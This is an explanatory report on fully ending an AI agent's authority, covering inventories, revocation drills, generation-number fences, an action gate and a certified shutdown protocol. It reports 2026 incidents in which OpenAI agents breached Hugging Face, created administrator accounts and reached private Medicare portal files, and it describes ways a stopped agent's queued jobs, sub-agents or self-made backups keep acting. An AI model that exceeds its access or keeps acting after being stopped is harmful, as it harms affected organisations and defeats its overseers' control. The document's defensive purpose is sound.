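| Read a public product catalogue | Allow, perhaps for hours | A wrongly allowed request does almost no harm |
| Read customer records | Allow for a few minutes, then refuse | The company can't take back data that has left |
| Place an order or pay an invoice | Refuse, or hold for approval | A delay usually costs less than a wrong payment |
| Create a credential or give another agent access | Refuse at once | The new authority could outlast the outage |
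| Adjust equipment that keeps a patient alive | Allow, with a person able to stop it locally | A refusal could itself cause serious harm |

Holding a payment until the connection returns adds it to a queue, so the gateway must check the agent's permission again before releasing it.

In the rows that allow requests only for a limited time, the gateway counts from its last successful contact with the issuer. Suppose it allows five minutes and its clock may drift by ten seconds. If it loses contact just before the stop, it refuses the agent no later than five minutes and ten seconds after the stop. If the gateway works as designed, the administrator can rely on that limit without a receipt. If the gateway allows requests indefinitely, the administrator can't set a limit until someone restores the connection or shuts down the gateway.

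## How organisations find the gaps

The search for gaps starts with a list of the gateways, sub-agents, queued jobs and stored keys that each agent uses. A company can test whether a gateway blocks a stopped agent only if it knows that the gateway exists and that the agent uses it.

### An inventory of agents and what they hold

The Coalition for Secure AI makes visibility the first of three phases in its guidance. In this phase, a company finds and registers every agent, removes shared accounts and starts keeping action logs that nobody can alter. The registry records each agent's identifier and version, the identities it may run under, its owner, its risk tier and whether it is active, revoked or deprecated.

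Those fields are enough to find the agent and somebody to call. They leave out queued jobs, timers and grants to outside services, which an administrator also needs to know about before stopping the agent. A fuller entry for the purchasing agent might look like this:

| Inventory field | Example entry | Independent record to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of purchasing, with a named deputy | Staff directory |
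| Tokens | One access token, one refresh token | The issuer's list of live grants |
| Stored keys | Supplier's API key, held in the secret store | The store's access log and the supplier's own list of keys |
| Sub-agents | Supplier-comparison agent | The issuer's log of token exchanges |
| Queued work and timers | Bulk order at 14:00, hourly stock check | Queue and scheduler listings |
| Third-party grants | Access to the company's shared mailbox | The mail provider's list of authorised applications |

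The owner should have the authority to stop the agent and know what will fail when it stops. A deputy matters because the owner may be on holiday or have left the company when that decision is needed.

On its own, an inventory shows only what people believed when they filled it in, so an entry that reads "old key deleted in March" does not prove that the key was deleted.

It would take a survey to find out how many organisations keep such an inventory or test whether revocation works. GitGuardian and Token Security, both vendors, counted working keys and unused chatbots instead. Their figures suggest that neglected access is common among the things they look at, but a company with an excellent inventory can still leave old keys active, and a company without an inventory may, by luck, have no old keys active.

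### Comparing the inventory with other records

The next step is to compare the inventory with the records in the table's last column. If the inventory lists two tokens for the purchasing agent and the issuer lists three, the extra token may be left over from a test, or a thief may have obtained it with a stolen refresh token. Either way, an administrator who worked from the inventory at 10:00 would have missed it.

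The opposite mismatch, an entry that no issuer recognises, often just means that someone removed the credential without recording it. It can also mean that the company asked the wrong issuer and the credential still works elsewhere.

*The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), an invented exercise from the consultancy Synergetic Solutions, has a good example of the first kind. A small booking company has a policy that service credentials expire after 90 days, but nobody added its support agent's credential to the rotation list. When an engineer finally goes to revoke it, there are two credentials with the same name. Somebody created the second one eleven days earlier through the account of a contractor who had left in the spring, and the engineer finds it only by looking at the live credentials.

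OpenAI's technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face describes how responders removed 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's models had created. An inventory of the accounts that staff had set up would not have included them.

The same report shows how hard it is to know that a list is complete. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the family of research models involved had been shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from that family and shut it down too. It had little traffic, which probably made it easier to overlook.

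A comparison can cover only the records the company thinks to ask for. Vercel's list of suppliers, for example, would not have led anyone to the Context.ai grant. A secret store's log shows which program fetched a key but not where the program put it afterwards. A weekly comparison will also miss a sub-agent that existed for twenty minutes between checks, even if the job it queued is still waiting.

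### Searching for use after a revocation

A company that keeps logs can also look for revocations that have already failed. For each revocation, it searches the enforcement points' logs for requests that were allowed after the revocation time and used the revoked credential or one derived from it. The search needs a small margin for differences between clocks.

Some late requests are expected. If the order system stores the issuer's responses for 30 seconds, it may still allow a request 20 seconds after the stop. That delay can't explain a request allowed 41 minutes after the stop, so the company should find out which credential the request carried and which system accepted it.

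The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording the agent, the person it acts for, the resource, the decision and the reason for each significant action. A company should then be able to reconstruct which agents were active at a given time and what they were allowed to do. The guidance's list of event types includes issuing and rotating a credential but omits revocation events, although its invoice-processing example includes them. A company that copies the list should add revocation, so that it has a starting time when it searches for later activity.

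A search for the purchasing agent's name finds nothing at 14:00 because the bulk order reaches the order system under the worker's service key. The Coalition's guidance includes a correlation identifier, a label that links related events in one workflow. If the agent's software puts that label in the queued message and the worker passes it on, a search can connect the order to the agent that requested it.

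South points out that services commonly log a call an agent makes for a user as though the user had made it. Shared credentials also make requests hard to trace. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for an internal software store, by design, so the credential alone could not show which workload had sent a request.

The logs should come from the system that received the requests rather than from the agent, because the agent's log can't show requests that someone else made with its credential. In Synergetic Solutions' exercise, the agent's log shows a burst of changes that began at 02:40. The log of the interface the agent called shows that someone else had already used the same credential at 01:10, from an address outside the agent's network.

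Refused requests can also reveal gaps. If a gateway keeps rejecting the same revoked token every five minutes, some program still holds the token and is still sending it, and that program may hold other credentials.

A search that finds no late requests is harder to interpret. The revocation may have worked, or the agent may have had nothing to do that night and nobody tried the token. The log may also not go back far enough, for example if it covers 30 days and the last use was 40 days ago. If nobody has used a path since the revocation, someone has to attempt a request on it to learn whether the revocation works there, because logs only record attempts.

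### Running a revocation drill

In a revocation drill, a company stops an agent on purpose and keeps trying to use its authority. For the purchasing company, the drill could go as follows:

1. Create a test agent with the same configuration and the same kinds of credentials as the real one. Create a second, identical agent that will stay active throughout.
2. Give both agents harmless work on every path in the inventory. This might include an order for a test product that no supplier ships, a row in a test table, a message to an internal mailbox, a task for a sub-agent and a job scheduled for later in the day. Label each piece of work so that its path is recognisable afterwards.
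3. Confirm that every path works, and measure the differences between the systems' clocks.
4. Stop the first agent with the procedure that staff would use in an incident. Write down when someone made the decision and when the dashboard reported success.
5. Keep presenting the stopped agent's credentials from a separate program, say every five seconds. Let the sub-agent and the scheduled job carry on.
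6. At each enforcement point, record the last request it accepted. At each destination, record the last effect.
7. Continue until the longest-lasting item has run or expired, then remove the test work and both agents.

The separate program in step 5 is easy to leave out. If the stop procedure kills the agent's process and nothing else uses its tokens, the gateways receive no late requests and all appear to pass.

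The second agent helps testers tell a successful revocation from an outage. If requests from both agents start failing at 10:00:20, the order system has probably gone down, so the failures don't show whether the revocation worked.

The harmless work has to pass through the same gateways as real work, because a drill in a separate test environment with its own gateway and cache settings would measure the wrong system. Using the real gateways makes the drill riskier than most tests, so a cautious company might start with paths that only read data or write to an unused table.

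Step 6 records requests and effects separately because an effect can occur well after its request. A gateway may accept a request to import 2,000 rows just before the stop, and the import may finish several minutes later. Recording effects at the destination, as Liu and colleagues did in their 16-machine test, also avoids relying on the gateway's record of what it refused.

In a tabletop exercise, unlike a drill, staff only talk through an imagined incident. In Synergetic Solutions' scenario, they discuss who may stop the agent while customers depend on it, and which evidence will disappear when someone revokes its credential. A company should probably settle these questions before a drill, since the measurement starts with a decision that someone must have the authority to make. But nobody sends a request during a tabletop exercise, so it can't show whether a gateway would refuse one.

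### An invented result

Suppose the company stops its test agent at 10:00:00 and the dashboard shows "Agent disabled" at 10:00:04. All the times below are invented.

| Path | Last accepted request | Last effect | Delay after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier catalogue, through a broker | 09:59:58 | 09:59:58 | None |
| Order system, which stores the issuer's answers for 30 seconds | 10:00:25 | 10:00:26 | 26 seconds |
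| Document gateway, which polls every 60 seconds | 10:00:50 | 10:00:51 | 51 seconds |
| Import already running at the stop | 09:59:40 | 10:06:10 | 6 minutes 10 seconds |
| Price service, with the sub-agent's self-contained token | 10:54:55 | 10:54:56 | 54 minutes 56 seconds |
| Scheduled test order, with the worker's own key | 14:00:02 | 14:00:03 | 4 hours 3 seconds |

The dashboard correctly showed that the issuer had recorded the change to the account, but that is only the first of the six stages that Liu and colleagues define. A company that measured its response time from the dashboard would report four seconds, even though the test agent's authority could still be used to place an order four hours later.

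The average delay across the six paths is about 50 minutes, and the median is about three and a half minutes. The residual window depends on the slowest path, so neither figure measures it. Adding four paths that stop immediately would lower the average to about 30 minutes without making anything safer, because the scheduled order would still go out at 14:00. Drill reports to managers should therefore name the slowest path.

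Even the slowest result depends on when the drill took place. The sub-agent's token had 55 minutes left, and a newer one would have lasted longer. The scheduled job had a four-hour delay because it was set for 14:00, and a job set for Friday would have had a delay of days. It helps to repeat the drill at different times and to compare each result with the longest delay the settings allow. A result above that limit means the company has misunderstood how the path works.

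The drill should also run at least once with a gateway cut off from the system that notifies it. The document gateway stops in under a minute when everything is working, but it might allow requests indefinitely after losing contact, and only a drill with that fault would show this.

Now suppose a developer once pasted a personal API key into the purchasing agent's configuration and nobody recorded it. The drill gives the test agent no work that uses the key, so the table still has six rows and a four-hour maximum, even if the key would keep working for a year. Four hours is therefore a lower bound on how long the agent could keep acting after it is stopped, however carefully the company measured it.

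Organisations can find some of the missing paths by working backwards from what the real agent did. They take a month of its orders, messages and database changes and match each one to a path in the inventory. An action that matches no listed path suggests that the inventory is missing one. This method won't find paths that went unused that month. A new test agent won't have the odd keys and half-forgotten timers that a real agent has collected over a year.

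### Two delays in discovery

In a drill, the company knows which agent it will stop and chooses when. In a real incident, it first has to learn that its agent is involved, and the residual window doesn't start until someone decides to stop the agent. Two cases from 2026 show how much time can pass before that decision.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' access | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
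| OpenAI connects or records it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| From first access to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | Up to 55 days |
| From first access to notification | 9 days | 84 days |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, which it did not yet connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack.

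The discovery came partly from a revocation request, a detail Willison (2026) calls his favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. In effect, the two companies compared their lists of credentials and found a match without setting out to.

After an alert on 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, the company revoked agents' credentials after an outage, and it resumed cyber evaluations two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these earlier events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

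The Medicare case took much longer. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine reached non-public files on an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found the incident in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the government 29 days after that date.

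OpenAI had sent the email to an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, collects security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline at six that evening, more than five days after the email arrived. An inventory listing an urgent contact at each outside service an agent uses would have helped with some of this delay, but nobody had planned for the agent to get into this portal's private files.

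OpenAI said in its email that its agent had not used a private account or password. With no credential to revoke, a search for revoked credentials would have found nothing. The useful evidence was OpenAI's record of the agent's actions and Services Australia's record of requests to the portal. Services Australia was still reviewing its logs on 18 September to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI had reported.

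### What OpenAI has said it will change

Under the action plan in its technical report, OpenAI is introducing a minimum standard of monitoring across its research systems, including those that manage identities and access. It is also building tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task. Teams that receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also promises to specify which teams must respond and who may decide to pause or end the affected work.

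The plan covers revocation in much less detail. It doesn't set a maximum time for a revoked credential to stop working everywhere, and it doesn't mention revocation drills. OpenAI does plan to run automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, and these could include attempts to use revoked credentials.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim may be true, but OpenAI built the monitoring and already knew what to look for. The outside evidence doesn't settle this. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period didn't include the week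 in which OpenAI discovered its own involvement.

### Off-boarding a retired agent

Organisations retire most agents without an incident, when a project closes or a newer agent replaces them. South distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active access, from off-boarding, which permanently removes its identity and everything attached to it. After a company revokes an agent's tokens, the agent may still have a registration and trusted relationships with other services, which somebody could later use to restore its access.

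For a company, South recommends roughly this sequence:

1. The identity server deletes the agent's identity and invalidates its credentials. Ideally it does this through SCIM, a protocol that companies use to create and remove accounts across many services. An extension that covers agents is still experimental.
2. The server notifies every connected organisation, for instance through the Shared Signals Framework.
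3. Each service removes the agent from its access lists.
4. Someone transfers or shuts down whatever the agent owned.

The Coalition for Secure AI has a similar list. When a company retires an agent, it must revoke the agent's identity, invalidate its tokens, erase its private keys, deal with any sensitive data the agent held and revoke the rights the agent passed to others. The coalition recommends automating these steps, which makes sense when a company retires agents every day.

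The Coalition's list has no item for queued or scheduled work. South's fourth step is broad enough to include it, but an administrator might take "whatever the agent owned" to mean only files. A company that adopts either list should explicitly add the agent's jobs and timers.

After the deletion, the company still has to check the access lists in the connected systems, because notifications can fail and automatic clean-ups can lag. South is also too optimistic in expecting the deletion to spread to every connected system and guarantee that the agent's rights are gone.

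After a company retires an agent, South wants its identity permanently removed, while the Coalition marks it as retired and keeps the logs for as long as the company's data rules allow. The Coalition's approach is better for finding gaps. If a request arrives in November from an agent that the company retired in August, someone needs a record that connects the identifier to the agent, its owner and its old sub-agents. The company can keep that record even after deleting all of the agent's permissions.

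Each retirement is also a chance to run the drill on a real agent, with all its accumulated keys and timers. The company can save the inventory entry before it deletes anything, then search the logs a day later and again after the last known token, job or key should have ended. Any request from the agent that a service accepts in that time shows a path missing from the off-boarding list.

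## Ending an agent's authority completely

An inventory or a drill can find most of the keys, jobs and sub-agents through which a stopped agent could still act, but a company can't be sure it has found them all. It can depend less on that list by adding a check in the systems that carry out the agent's actions. The purchasing agent's authority may be spread over several tokens, a queued job and an unrecorded key, but most of what it can do goes through three company systems that place orders, pay invoices and send mail.

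### Checking at the point of effect

Revoking the agent's credentials doesn't stop the bulk order at 14:00, because the worker places it with a service key that other departments' jobs also need. A check in the order system can refuse the order whichever credential is used. Surapani and colleagues argue for checking each of an agent's tool calls in this way. They draw on complete mediation, a long-standing security principle that a system should check every attempted action at the point of use rather than rely on a broad credential granted at the start.

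The order system has to determine whose authority an order depends on, but a service key identifies only the worker. So the order needs a label showing where it came from and whether that authority is still current.

### A fence with a generation number

Suppose the purchasing agent's authority has a generation number, currently 7. The issuer writes "purchasing agent, generation 7" into a signed label, which goes into the agent's tokens, its sub-agents' tokens and every job it queues. The fence is a check in the order system, which stores the lowest generation it will accept and refuses anything older. To stop the agent, the administrator raises that minimum to 8.

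| Request after the stop | Credential | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's order at 10:05 | Its own access token, still valid | Purchasing agent, 7 | Refused |
| Sub-agent's order at 10:30 | Its own access token, still valid | Purchasing agent, 7 | Refused |
| Bulk order at 14:00 | Worker's service key, still valid | Purchasing agent, 7 | Refused |
| Legal department's order at 14:05 | The same service key | Legal department, 3 | Accepted |
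| Old job from before the company used labels | The same service key | None | Refused |

Rejecting unlabelled work, as in the last row, is a choice. It is inconvenient because the company has to label all its legitimate jobs before it can switch the fence on. But if the order system accepted unlabelled work, anyone could get past the fence by leaving the label off.

The issue-time cut-off for tokens works in a similar way, but a generation number doesn't depend on two machines' clocks agreeing, and it can be stored with a job that outlives its token. The number must never go down. If the company restarts the agent on Thursday, the agent gets generation 8, and a job left over from Monday is still rejected even if a faulty queue delivers it again. Raising the number must also not give the stopped agent a new grant, as would happen if an issuer automatically renewed its token with generation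 8.

Each destination needs its own fence, and the new minimum has to reach all of them, with the same delivery problems as any other revocation. But the administrator has fewer destinations to reach than agents, because an agent can create another fifty sub-agents in a minute but can't create another order system.

### A gate outside the agent's software

Many companies can't change the code of their order system. Khan built a separate program, SoundGate, that an agent's tools must ask before they act. A small wrapper around each tool (22 lines of Python in the tests) submits the planned action and performs it only if the gate releases it. The submission names the run it belongs to, gives the action a key such as "order 4471", and states whether a person has to approve it. The gate then applies these rules in order:

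1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action in the same run, it refuses the action as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

Cancelling a run overrides approval and discards any actions the approval gate was holding for it, so a manager who clicks "approve" a minute later does not release them. A hold blocks only the submitted action, and the agent can keep reading and planning in the meantime.

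In Khan's framework tests, some threads outlived a cancelled run. Such a thread can continue computing, but the gate blocks the next action it submits. The gate also blocked the failures that Khan had reproduced in all six frameworks. An action took effect while the run was waiting for approval in 215 of 1,200 LangGraph runs driven by live models, and in none of another 1,200 with the gate in place.

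The software has to use the same key each time it retries an action, because the gate can't recognise a duplicate that arrives with a new key.

SoundGate cancels individual runs, but an agent can have many. If the purchasing agent starts a new run at 10:02 under a new name, the gate has no record of a cancellation and lets it act. Similarly, the gate will refuse the bulk order at 14:00 only if the worker submits it under the run that queued it. A generation number shared by all of the agent's runs and jobs would fix both problems.

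The gate also can't recall what it has released. Suppose it releases a tool at 09:59:58, the machine stalls for thirty seconds, and the tool sends the order at 10:00:28. The gate worked correctly, but the order still went out after the stop. A fence inside the order system would have rejected the order, and is the better choice where a company can add one.

### What the gate costs and what it requires

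Khan measured the delay on simulated customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, running 20 episodes with the gate and 20 without. The gate approved each change to stored data automatically. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change, with a maximum of 3.3, and refused none of the 20 legitimate changes. A typical episode took about 37 seconds with or without the gate. Twenty episodes is a small sample, but a larger one would hardly change the conclusion, because a millisecond is tiny compared with a model call that takes seconds.

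A gate that saves each decision to disk before responding took roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. A version spread over three servers, with a simulated network delay of 10 milliseconds, took about 21 milliseconds. A company should accept the slower response times, because a gate that loses its record of cancellations in a crash would allow a stopped agent to act again.

The guarantee holds only if every effect passes through the gate, and a tool that a developer forgot to wrap can bypass it. Khan therefore also tested having the operating system enforce the rule by letting the tools reach only the gate's network address. An unwrapped tool then fails with a network error on first use, so the developer discovers the omission then rather than during an incident. The gate, or a broker beside it, would have to carry out the released actions. Files on shared disks and messages between programs on the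 same machine need separate restrictions, and Khan demonstrated all of this only on Linux.

When a tool can't reach the gate, it has to refuse to act, so an outage at the gate stops the agent's work. The gate's code can also have defects. Random testing exposed one that could release the same held action twice. An exhaustive check of a model of the gate then found a second, smaller defect, and Khan fixed both.

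### When cancellation, revocation and exit all succeed

The company could still ask why it needs fences if it cancels the agent's tasks, revokes its tokens and ends its process with care. The answer is Zhu and Wang's counterexample, in which a queued message outlasts all three steps. For the purchasing agent, it works as follows:

1. At 09:58 the agent reserves forty pallets at a supplier and puts a message on a queue that will confirm the purchase.
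2. At 10:00 the administrator asks the agent's software to cancel the task and receives a success reply.
3. The administrator revokes the token that started the task, and the issuer confirms it.
4. The agent's process exits.
5. At 10:10 a remote worker picks up the message and turns the reservation into a purchase.

Steps 2 to 4 all succeeded, but none of them affected the message. An administrator who anticipates this might shut down the worker. In the counterexample, however, the worker also serves a second principal, such as the legal department, whose grant is valid and whose work would stop too. If the worker keeps running, it might use the legal department's grant to complete the purchasing agent's order, which that grant never covered.

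VERA's rule can show that the worker should keep its authority, but it doesn't settle what happens to a message the worker has already received. The company has to stop the work tied to that message while the worker keeps running.

### Zhu and Wang's protocol, step by step

The protocol that Zhu and Wang published in September 2026 starts with a single permanent record. The record retires the old generation of authority, which they call an epoch, and forbids the issuer from creating, extending or passing on any grant under it. It also fixes two lists, one of every system where the old authority could have an effect and one of every message already sent under it. Neither list can grow afterwards, so the administrator has a fixed set to work through.

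The record alone doesn't stop actions already under way, so each system on the first list must also install a fence at the point where an effect becomes final. Zhu and Wang call this point a sink. Queues, schedulers and credential servers get equivalent checks, so a timer set under generation 7 can't start new work either.

Some requests will arrive after the retirement is recorded but before the fence is installed. If the administrator retires the authority at 10:00:05 and the order system installs its fence at 10:00:20, an order that arrives at 10:00:12 is still accepted. The protocol allows this but requires the order system to produce a signed receipt later, showing that it accepted the order before installing the fence. The order system's own log shows which came first, so nobody has to compare clocks on different machines.

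The next step is to account for messages in transit. The agent's server may correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and the supplier's server that it has nothing left to do, while a message is still travelling between them. Each message therefore has a unique identifier. The sender records it once, and the receiver records its outcome, which must be acceptance, refusal at a fence or enforced expiry. A system that accepts a message must then account for the resulting work.

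Comparing totals isn't enough, because a duplicate can hide a missing message. If the sender sent messages 1, 2 and 3 and the receiver got 1, 2 and 2 again, each side counts three even though message 3 is missing.

Shared work needs a new decision before it can continue. The remote worker may keep a task only if another current grant authorizes it on its own. The system must check that grant again, move the task to it in one step and issue a receipt that can't be used twice. The task itself must not change, and its effects must not widen. If company policy requires approval from both the purchasing and legal departments, the legal department's grant alone isn't sufficient and the task ends.

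A separate program checks all this evidence before it signs a certificate. Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never issues a false certificate, provided that the first list is complete, every fence works and the systems report honestly. For example, the proof doesn't cover a payment service that nobody put on the list, and an inventory would miss that service too.

### Ended, not ended or cannot tell

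The checking program gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the old authority has ended at every listed system. "Not quiescent" means the program has found something still live, such as an open reservation. This verdict applies even if other systems haven't replied. "Indeterminate" means the program has found nothing live but lacks the evidence to rule it out.

When a supplier's server doesn't reply to a cancellation, it may have dropped the job or be about to run it, and waiting longer doesn't help to tell which. Many programs would still treat the third case as success after a while. They send a cancellation, wait sixty seconds, get no reply and report that the job is gone. Zhu and Wang rule out inferring success from a timeout, exhausted retries, a majority vote or the agent's own statement that it has stopped.

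An administrator can rely on a token's expiry time if the receiving system enforces it. If the order system rejects a token after 10:55 and its clock is accurate to within two minutes, the administrator knows that the system will not accept the token after 10:57. A timeout doesn't show that a token has stopped working, because it only measures how long the administrator was willing to wait.

Under a rule this strict, some shutdowns may never get a certificate. If a supplier has gone out of business, or its interface offers no way to look up a job, the result stays at "cannot tell" forever. The company can cut off the connection or warn its bank, but it shouldn't record the agent as stopped.

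### What the 17 tests covered

All 17 cases in Zhu and Wang's test suite had the expected outcome. In the most informative cases, an effect was already scheduled and only a fence blocked it. In each of these, the program confirmed that the work was waiting before the intervention and that the cancellation reply arrived before the effect occurred. The intervention was therefore the only difference between the runs.

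The fence also held in one case where the system restarted, and in another where a second process had loaded its data before the stop and still treated the old authority as current. Eleven of the cases received a verdict, which was "ended" in six, "not ended" in three and "cannot tell" in two. The other six cases included the two runs with cancellation alone and attempts to cheat, such as reopening a closed transfer.

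A separately written checker agreed on all 17 results. The researchers then altered recorded runs in 44 ways, recalculating the digital fingerprints so the forgeries looked intact, and the checker rejected every one.

The tests used no live providers. Their effects were harmless records on one machine, and labels such as "MCP task" or "queue" represented kinds of service but didn't connect to any. The full counterexample, with its shared worker, is an argument and was not tested. The tests give good reason to believe that the program follows its own rules, but they can't show whether a real mail provider or supplier could install a fence and supply the receipts, which is probably where a company would have the most trouble.

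### Stopping the purchasing agent in the right order

A company can follow the same sequence with a much simpler setup. The example below uses invented times and assumes that the company's order, payment and mail systems can all enforce a fence.

| Time | Step | What the administrator does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Decide | Records the time and which authority is to end |
| 10:00:05 | Block new grants | Stops the issuer from renewing the agent's tokens or issuing tokens to its sub-agents, closes the scheduler to its new jobs, and raises the generation to 8 |
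| 10:00:20 | Fence | Gets confirmation from the order, payment and mail systems that they refuse generation 7 |
| 10:01 | Revoke | Revokes the refresh token, any access tokens that allow it, and the keys that only this agent uses |
| 10:03 | Drain or cancel | Saves the list of jobs and remote tasks, deletes the bulk order, suspends the hourly stock check, asks the supplier to release the forty pallets, lets a payment in progress finish, and then ends the process |
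| 10:20 | Verify | Presents the old tokens and a harmless generation 7 job from a separate program, and compares the list of jobs with the records at each destination |

Blocking new grants comes first because every later step depends on the list of grants no longer growing. If the administrator began by revoking tokens, the agent could use one that was still valid to get another. The administrator would then have to restart the remaining steps, but perhaps no one would notice the new token.

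The fence on orders and payments comes before revocation because revocation is slow and probably incomplete. If finding and revoking eight credentials takes five minutes, an agent that makes a call every two seconds can make 150 calls in that time, but the fence prevents any of them from placing an order. Revocation is still necessary because the fence doesn't stop the agent from reading customer records.

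Without a fence, workers would keep running jobs while someone cleaned the queues. If 200 jobs are waiting and a worker runs one every three seconds, 100 of them would run during a five-minute clean-up. With the fence in place, the jobs fail when they reach the order system. Someone should still delete them, since failed jobs retry, fill up the dead-letter queue and confuse anyone who checks it later.

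The administrator ends the agent's process late in this procedure because its memory may hold the only handles for cancelling remote tasks, and by 10:03 it can do little harm through the fenced systems. If the agent is damaging something that has no fence, the administrator should kill the process at once and accept that some handles will be lost.

The sub-agent that compares suppliers also works for the legal department. It loses its purchasing tasks at the fence but keeps its legal tasks, which run under the legal department's own grant. If a purchasing task is still worth finishing, somebody has to authorise it again.

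After 10:00:20 the agent's old authority can't place an order, make a payment or send mail through the company's systems, although the sub-agent's token stays valid until 10:55. Cancelling the pallet reservation takes longer. At 10:03 the reservation is still open, so the authority has not ended. At 10:20 the supplier has replied only "request received", so the verdict is "cannot tell". At 10:40 a person at the supplier confirms the release by phone. Without that call, the verdict would have stayed "cannot tell" until 17:00, when the reservation was due to become a sale.

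### Effects that remain and work that has to finish

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If it emailed a price list to the wrong supplier at 09:59, the supplier still has the list. Zhu and Wang exclude such effects from their certificate, along with anything the agent has already learned and any physical consequences. Asking for a refund or recalling a delivery is new work that needs its own authorisation, and the stopped agent shouldn't do it.

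Actions with two steps are the hardest to handle. A card payment often begins with an authorisation, which sets money aside, and continues with a capture, which collects it. If the fence blocks the agent between the two steps, the money stays set aside and the supplier isn't paid. Khan's gate can treat each step as a separate action but can't make them succeed or fail together. Khan suggests requiring human approval for the step that can't be reversed.

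The company therefore has to decide in advance, for each kind of action, whether to complete or reverse one that is half-finished. An unused authorisation can be released, but a database migration that has moved 60% of the records may be safer to complete. In either case, a clean-up program can do the work under its own narrow grant, which might permit only releasing that authorisation or finishing that migration. This takes some preparation, but an exemption that lets the old agent "finish up" would preserve its authority in the systems where the company most wanted to end it.

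### Backup programs that start when the agent disappears

Companies often run a second program to monitor an important one in case it crashes. Suppose a backup at the purchasing company places a standing order for essentials whenever the agent hasn't reported for fifteen minutes. The administrator ends the agent's process at 10:03, and at 10:18 the backup starts ordering. The backup has its own login and schedule, and it is working as designed. Kubernetes replacing a deleted Pod is a simpler example.

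A fence blocks the backup's orders if they carry the purchasing agent's label. If the backup runs under the operations department's authority, the fence correctly lets its orders through. The company may want this, since the office still needs supplies, but the backup may share the fault that made someone stop the agent. The inventory should list anything that starts when the agent stops acting, and the administrator should decide whether to let the backup run before ending the agent's process. An agent that can schedule jobs could also have created its own backup, which is another reason to close the scheduler early.

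### Two legal duties to stop

European law has for years required something like this of investment firms that trade by algorithm. In an emergency, they must be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, sets out the requirement, and UK law retains it. It covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, reads the article as requiring firms to be able to pull outstanding orders from any or all trading venues.

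Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This duty doesn't apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Stand-alone high-risk systems are those for certain uses in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same two dates. An agent that buys office supplies would probably not count as high-risk.

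Article 12 of the trading rule applies to pending orders, so a firm that switched off its algorithm but left its orders standing at an exchange would not comply. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to the system itself, so a provider could more plausibly argue that a button which halts an agent's program is enough, even with a bulk order still scheduled for 14:00. A regulator could disagree by citing the article's reference to a safe state, but the article doesn't mention work that the system has already handed to others.

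The trading rule is the better model for agents, especially its requirement to trace every order to its source. But it is easier to follow in trading, because a venue holds a list of a firm's open orders and has a standard command for cancelling them, while an email can't be cancelled once it is sent. Article 12 also covers only cancellation. An algorithm that is still running could send a new order a second later, so a firm has to block new orders as well.

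### Is a complete stop practical?

The gate delays each action by only one to twenty milliseconds, but the preparation takes a lot of work. Somebody has to find every tool that can have an effect, label jobs in queues that other teams own, and test that old jobs fail for the right reason. The full protocol also requires receipts and message records from each system, which few companies will want to build for an agent that orders paper. Fences on payments and orders alone would give such a company most of the benefit. The certificate makes more sense where somebody has to prove to a court or regulator that an agent had no authority left.

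An agent's authority is harder to end on systems that belong to someone else. The company can block requests the agent hasn't sent yet by routing them all through its own gateway, but it depends on the other system's operator to cancel those already sent. In trading, Article 18 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which the UK's FCA reproduces in its handbook, requires a venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders on request if the member is technically unable to do so. The AI Act's stop requirement puts no similar duty on the services an agent uses. A large customer could write one into its contracts, with a telephone number and a time limit, but a small company will mostly have to take what its suppliers offer. It can at least avoid making reservations with them that automatically become purchases.

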